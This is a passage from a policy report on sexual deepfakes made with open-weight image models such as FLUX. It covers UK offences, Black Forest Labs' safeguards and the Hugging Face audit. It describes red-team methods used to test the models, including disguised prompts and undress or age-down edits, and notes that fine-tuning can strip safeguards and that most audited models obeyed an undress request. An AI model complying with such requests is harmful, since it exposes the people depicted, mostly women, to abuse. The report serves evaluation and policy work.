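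These services must have systems for removing illegal content once they know about it. Levitt told peers that, once the tool offence was in force, illegal content would include content that supplies or offers nudification tools. A host can therefore face both prosecution and regulatory action over an undressing LoRA, whereas the US removal duty probably does not cover the LoRA.

Since 29 June 2026, providers have also had to operate systems designed to take down a reported intimate image within 48 hours. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), confirms that the duty applies to both user-to-user and search services. The duty also covers copies that the provider identifies as "substantially the same", which is wider than the American rule on identical copies. The provider may leave the content up if it considers that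 the image is not an unlawfully shared intimate image, or that the report did not come from the person shown or someone acting for them.

Ministers also wanted to make the creation and requesting offences priority offences, which would oblige services to assess the risk of these offences in advance and work to prevent them instead of waiting for reports. Parliament enacted a schedule, *Offences relating to semen-defaced images, intimate photographs or films and voyeurism*, to amend the law in this area. But the section that introduces it took effect in June only for specified purposes, so parts of the schedule may not apply yet.

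The Act is poorly suited to a service that only returns a generated picture to the customer who asked for it, because the customer encounters nothing from other users. Black Forest Labs' own service works this way, and the same problem arose with Grok. According to Kidron, Ofcom announced in February 2026 that it could not enforce against Grok itself and would act against X over the distribution of the images. On 2 March the government proposed a power to extend the Act to AI services by regulation. House of Commons Library (2026) lists this power among the amendments the Lords made. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, said that chatbot providers would have to protect users from illegal content, including sexual deepfakes. Kidron said officials had told her that the policy covered only chatbots, which could exclude a service that only generates images. The proposal would not let Ofcom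 supervise model weights that people run on their own computers.

| Provision | Status | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Creating or requesting a sexual deepfake of an adult | In force since 6 February 2026 | England and Wales |
| Making or supplying a generator | In force since 29 June 2026 | England and Wales, and UK nationals and bodies abroad |
| Removal of reported images within 48 hours | In force since 29 June 2026 | UK |
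| Priority status for creating and requesting | Uncertain; schedule only partly in force | UK |
| Duties on AI chatbots | Depend on further regulations | UK |
| Court orders to delete images after conviction | Not yet in force | England and Wales |
| Generators of child sexual abuse images | Not yet in force | UK |

### Generators of child sexual abuse images

The last entry in the table is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of five years. It will apply to anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers a thing made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marks the offence as prospective, but making the images is already a crime.

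Possessing a LoRA trained for this purpose will be an offence, unlike possessing one that undresses adults. A general FLUX model should fall outside the offence, since nobody made it for that use. Kidron tried to close this gap by requiring providers to assess whether their services could produce such images and to reduce any risk they found. The government argued that this would duplicate the Online Safety Act, and the Lords rejected the proposal by 145 votes to 121.

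### The six parties under UK law

Suppose the colleague in the six-party case is an adult, and she and the user both live in England. The user commits an offence by creating the picture, probably another by requesting it from the website, and a third by posting it. The police could act before he posts anything, but she is unlikely to know about the picture by then. If he keeps it private, the police may discover it only when they search a device for some other reason.

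The website's operator commits the tool offence and has no realistic defence, because the service exists to do what the precautions are supposed to prevent. The operator may also be guilty of assisting the user's crime. Parliament ruled out liability for assisting the requesting offence, but not the creation offence. The LoRA's maker is guilty of making and supplying a generator. If either is a foreigner working abroad, prosecutors would have to show that the supply took place in England.

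The host is safe from prosecution for storing the LoRA while it doesn't know what the file is. It must remove the file promptly after a specific complaint, and it should not run the LoRA for its users at all. The social platform must take down the picture and any near-identical copies it identifies within 48 hours of a valid report.

Black Forest Labs is probably not liable for releasing the base model. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a reasonable person would regard FLUX as supplied for making these images, that the company had not taken every reasonable precaution, and that it had supplied the weights in England.

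## How developers and hosts of open weights have responded

Black Forest Labs tries to prevent sexual deepfakes by filtering its training data, fine-tuning its models to resist sexual requests, attaching conditions to most of its open-weight licences and, after release, asking websites to take down abusive tools. Filtering and fine-tuning change the weights, so every copy of the file keeps their effect. The company can only enforce licence conditions and make takedown requests against people it can find.

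### Filtering and fine-tuning

Removing nude pictures from the training data should make a model worse at producing nudity. The company also removes known images of child sexual abuse, but that alone would not prevent a model from producing such images, because it can combine features of lawful pictures into an unlawful one.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection charity, announced in March 2025 that Black Forest Labs had joined as a member, seven months after FLUX.1 came out (IWF, 2025). Membership gave the company access to a list of more than 2.7 million hashes, or digital fingerprints, that help it recognise known child abuse images. The list can't identify new images and doesn't cover nude adults, so the company needs other filters for most of the material relevant to adult sexual deepfakes.

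Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task, in this case suppressing certain concepts so that a request to undress someone in an uploaded photograph produces a harmless image. The model may return the picture without the requested change, crop it or obscure part of it.

NVIDIA's page for FLUX.1 Kontext describes how outside evaluators attacked 21 saved versions of the image-editing model before its 2025 release. It describes the final versions as showing "very high resilience" but gives no failure rates.

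### The Cinder evaluation

Black Forest Labs published more about FLUX.2. It hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test the models before each of five open-weight releases, using about 3,800 prompts. Some prompts were direct requests for prohibited images. Others were disguised requests or attempts to assemble such an image from harmless parts. Attacks that started from a photograph included attempts to undress a clothed person, make someone look younger or merge several people into one scene. Human labellers judged whether each result was a potential sexual deepfake or child abuse image.

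In February 2026 Black Forest Labs reported that the five models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Fine-tuning had cut failures by 77–98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. This reduction presumably came on top of any from filtering, which happens before training starts. The small [klein] models, which are the most likely to run on home computers, did best.

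Black Forest Labs commissioned these tests and chose what to publish. It reported each model's failure rate only relative to that of the worst model, Hunyuan Image 3.0. Absolute rates matter because an abuser can try repeatedly. If a model failed on 5% of attempts, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one prohibited picture. At 0.5%, the chance would be about 10%. The published comparison is compatible with either failure rate. It also combines adult deepfakes with child abuse images, and text prompts with photo edits, so nobody can work out from it how often FLUX.2 will undress an adult in a photograph.

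A larger gap is that Cinder did not test models altered with fine-tuning or a LoRA. People often alter FLUX, and Hawkins and colleagues counted thousands of variants. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power that an abuser needs. This is plausible, since the abuser has to supply content that the model never learned. But one capable person can remove the safeguards from open weights and upload the result for everyone else.

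The figures do not apply to FLUX 3. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a document that EU law requires, lists no earlier model on which FLUX 3 depends. It describes more than a billion training images and more than a million hours of video, and covers safety only in general terms, such as "safety-filtered" datasets. Evidence about modification would be especially useful for FLUX 3 Image Klein, because Black Forest Labs released one version specifically for fine-tuning.

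The same document lists Black Forest Labs Inc., in San Francisco, as the provider of FLUX 3 and the Freiburg company as its authorised representative in the EU.

### Licence conditions, and a model without them

Black Forest Labs has made its non-commercial licence stricter. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* originally banned unlawful uses in general but did not mention intimate images or require filters. Version 2.1, which covers FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, forbids using the model "to generate unlawful content, including child sexual abuse material, or non-consensual intimate images". Users must either "implement and maintain content filtering measures" or review pictures before distributing them. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* give paying customers the same choice.

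Version 2.1 also forbids users from circumventing protections or enabling functions that the model disables. An undressing LoRA would very probably breach this term. Any breach ends the licence automatically.

A person who shows the pictures to nobody complies with the filter clause without installing a filter, because they have nothing to review before distribution. Making a non-consensual intimate image would still breach the ban, but the company would have no way of knowing. The person depicted can't enforce the licence either, because Black Forest Labs excludes third-party rights.

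Black Forest Labs knows who some of its users are, because anyone who downloads FLUX.2 [dev] from its official page, *FLUX.2-dev*, must agree to share contact information. According to the model's description, *FLUX.2 dev*, the company may approach known deployers at random to verify that they filter or review. But the licence lets users pass copies on, so the company has no complete list of users. It also looks for patterns of abuse after release and sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models. In its February account, it did not say how many requests it had sent or how many had worked.

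The Apache 2.0 licence for FLUX.2 [klein] 4B does not ban sexual deepfakes, require filters or provide for termination for abuse. Black Forest Labs lists non-consensual intimate imagery among prohibited uses on the model's page, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, but states that nothing on the page is "a restriction or modification to the license". The company supplies filters and encourages people to use them. It recommends this version for training LoRAs, and the page showed 229,349 downloads in a month.

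If a nudification website runs on FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, Black Forest Labs could tell the company hosting the site that the operator has no valid licence, and demand removal on copyright grounds. It could not make that argument if the site runs on the 4B model, but it could complain about misuse of the FLUX name, if the site uses it, or report a crime.

The safeguards in the weights remain, and the [klein] models' good results are a reasonable ground for releasing one of them more freely. But if the UK's "all reasonable steps" defence were tested in court, a prosecutor could ask why the company required filters for one model and only encouraged them for a smaller one.

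### The audit of Hugging Face

Hosts can add safeguards that developers leave out, especially when they run the models themselves. Hugging Face runs models through Spaces, which are demonstrations that people can use in a browser. It had 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, when the European nonprofit AI Forensics published an audit.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, collected the most-liked Spaces across 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures, though this method could miss filters that run outside a Space's own code. The researchers also gave nine leading image-editing models a single plain request to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven complied. The audit's text does not identify the seven,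 so the result does not show whether FLUX models comply with such requests.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which logged each request and always returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages, of which 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. These made up about 650 requests, or six in ten of all submissions, and 95% of the people targeted were women. Around 50 requests targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people, so the celebrity scandals are not representative of who is at risk.

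Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they did not advertise theirs for sexual use. The figure could also be too high, because people have to look elsewhere when a mainstream chatbot refuses their request, while almost any tool can remove a background. People who get an error message may also rephrase their request and try again. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand. Some of the pictures may have shown AI-generated people. Even so, several hundred attempts in a week is a lot for a few Spaces that nobody had promoted.

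Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also said filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically possible. WIRED reported both statements. Senator Maggie Hassan cited them in a letter asking the company for details by 20 August (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

AI Forensics responded on 5 August in an update to its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). It had built a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate imagery and used it to find such Spaces automatically. This method doesn't require filtering every prompt, so Hugging Face may have a workable alternative even if it is right about the obstacle it described. Hugging Face could test each image-editing Space before listing it and require an output filter from any that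 fails. The update gives no error rates, which Hugging Face would need before relying on the method.

### Why the hosts acted

Civitai, which already prohibited sexual images of real people, went further than Hugging Face in 2025 by banning all models made to depict real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the change to pressure from payment processors. Neither Minnesota's nudification law nor the UK tool offence existed at the time.

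Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where a public search tool made them easy to find.

Hugging Face seems to have acted in response to publicity. Its content policy already forbade sexual content "created without explicit consent" when, in July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models on the site explicitly for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Hugging Face removed some of them after the journalists sent it links, but left others up and did not ban the prolific uploaders. A spokesperson encouraged people to report violations.

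A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that a single user had uploaded more than a dozen LoRAs for making nude images of public figures, including sitting members of Congress. The LoRAs' filenames referred to a pornographic image model, not to FLUX.

The company's July 2026 promise to work on the "gap" also followed press coverage. The law may have contributed, since the US removal duty and the UK tool offence were both in force by then. Publicity can also lead to official action. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the audit's findings to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator.

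It is less clear why Black Forest Labs made its own changes. The company says its safeguards draw on guidance from the charity Thorn, the US standards agency and Ofcom. It was testing whether Kontext would produce sexual deepfakes in 2025, before the Grok scandal and before the new UK offences took effect. But companies prepare for laws they expect, so the dates don't rule out a legal motive.

### The dispute over open release

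Critics of open release argue that developers and hosts can foresee this misuse and should act before a tool reaches users. An AI Forensics researcher quoted by Hassan said that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not excuse Hugging Face from responsibility for "predictable outcomes".

In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues call for rules on the misuse of open-weight models and due-diligence duties for hosts, app stores and payment providers. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and connected 50 of them, including 46 women, with deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that linked to a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait. These findings support action against websites and search engines more strongly than action against model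 developers.

The technical evidence makes a stronger case for regulating developers. Fine-tuning removed at least 77% of the failures in FLUX.2 before release, and every unmodified copy keeps that improvement. With safety left to the people who deploy models, only 3% of the audited Spaces check their outputs.

The EU takes a similar approach in a ban in force since 2 December 2026, which matters to Black Forest Labs because the company is based partly in Germany. Bouchaud and Semenzin summarise the ban as covering AI systems designed to make non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse images, and systems without reasonable safeguards against making them.

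Withholding weights, as Black Forest Labs does with some of its models, would go further, because users could not remove the safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, noted that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse the kind of request that most of the audited models obeyed. But Grok, which was also a closed service, produced the undressing images of winter 2025–26. Withholding weights therefore helps only if the company also refuses such requests.

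Defenders of open release respond that the proper targets are the person who makes the picture and the operator who sells the service. These people are certainly the most blameworthy, but they are often hard to catch. Punishing them does not rule out requiring precautions from developers, so this argument leaves open what a developer should do.

Black Forest Labs also argues that open weights speed up research and let anyone from "kitchen table startups" to large companies build new tools. Its founding team's download figures show demand but don't measure benefit. These benefits are a good reason not to ban open release, but not a good reason to skip filtering and fine-tuning, because the company reports that FLUX remains among the most capable open models with both.

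The last argument is about foreign competition. Black Forest Labs describes itself as the only European and American lab releasing frontier open-weight models for visual generation, in competition with China's largest technology firms. If Western governments banned open release, some users would move to models that failed over ten times as often in Cinder's tests, which is a real drawback of a ban.

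A rule requiring safeguards, by contrast, would mean more changes for Black Forest Labs' rivals, because the company already has them. A duty on Hugging Face would apply equally to FLUX and to Chinese models hosted there. The availability of less guarded models also limits what Black Forest Labs can claim for its own precautions. Anyone determined to make a sexual deepfake can already download one of those models, so the safeguards in FLUX mainly stop people who don't look for an alternative.
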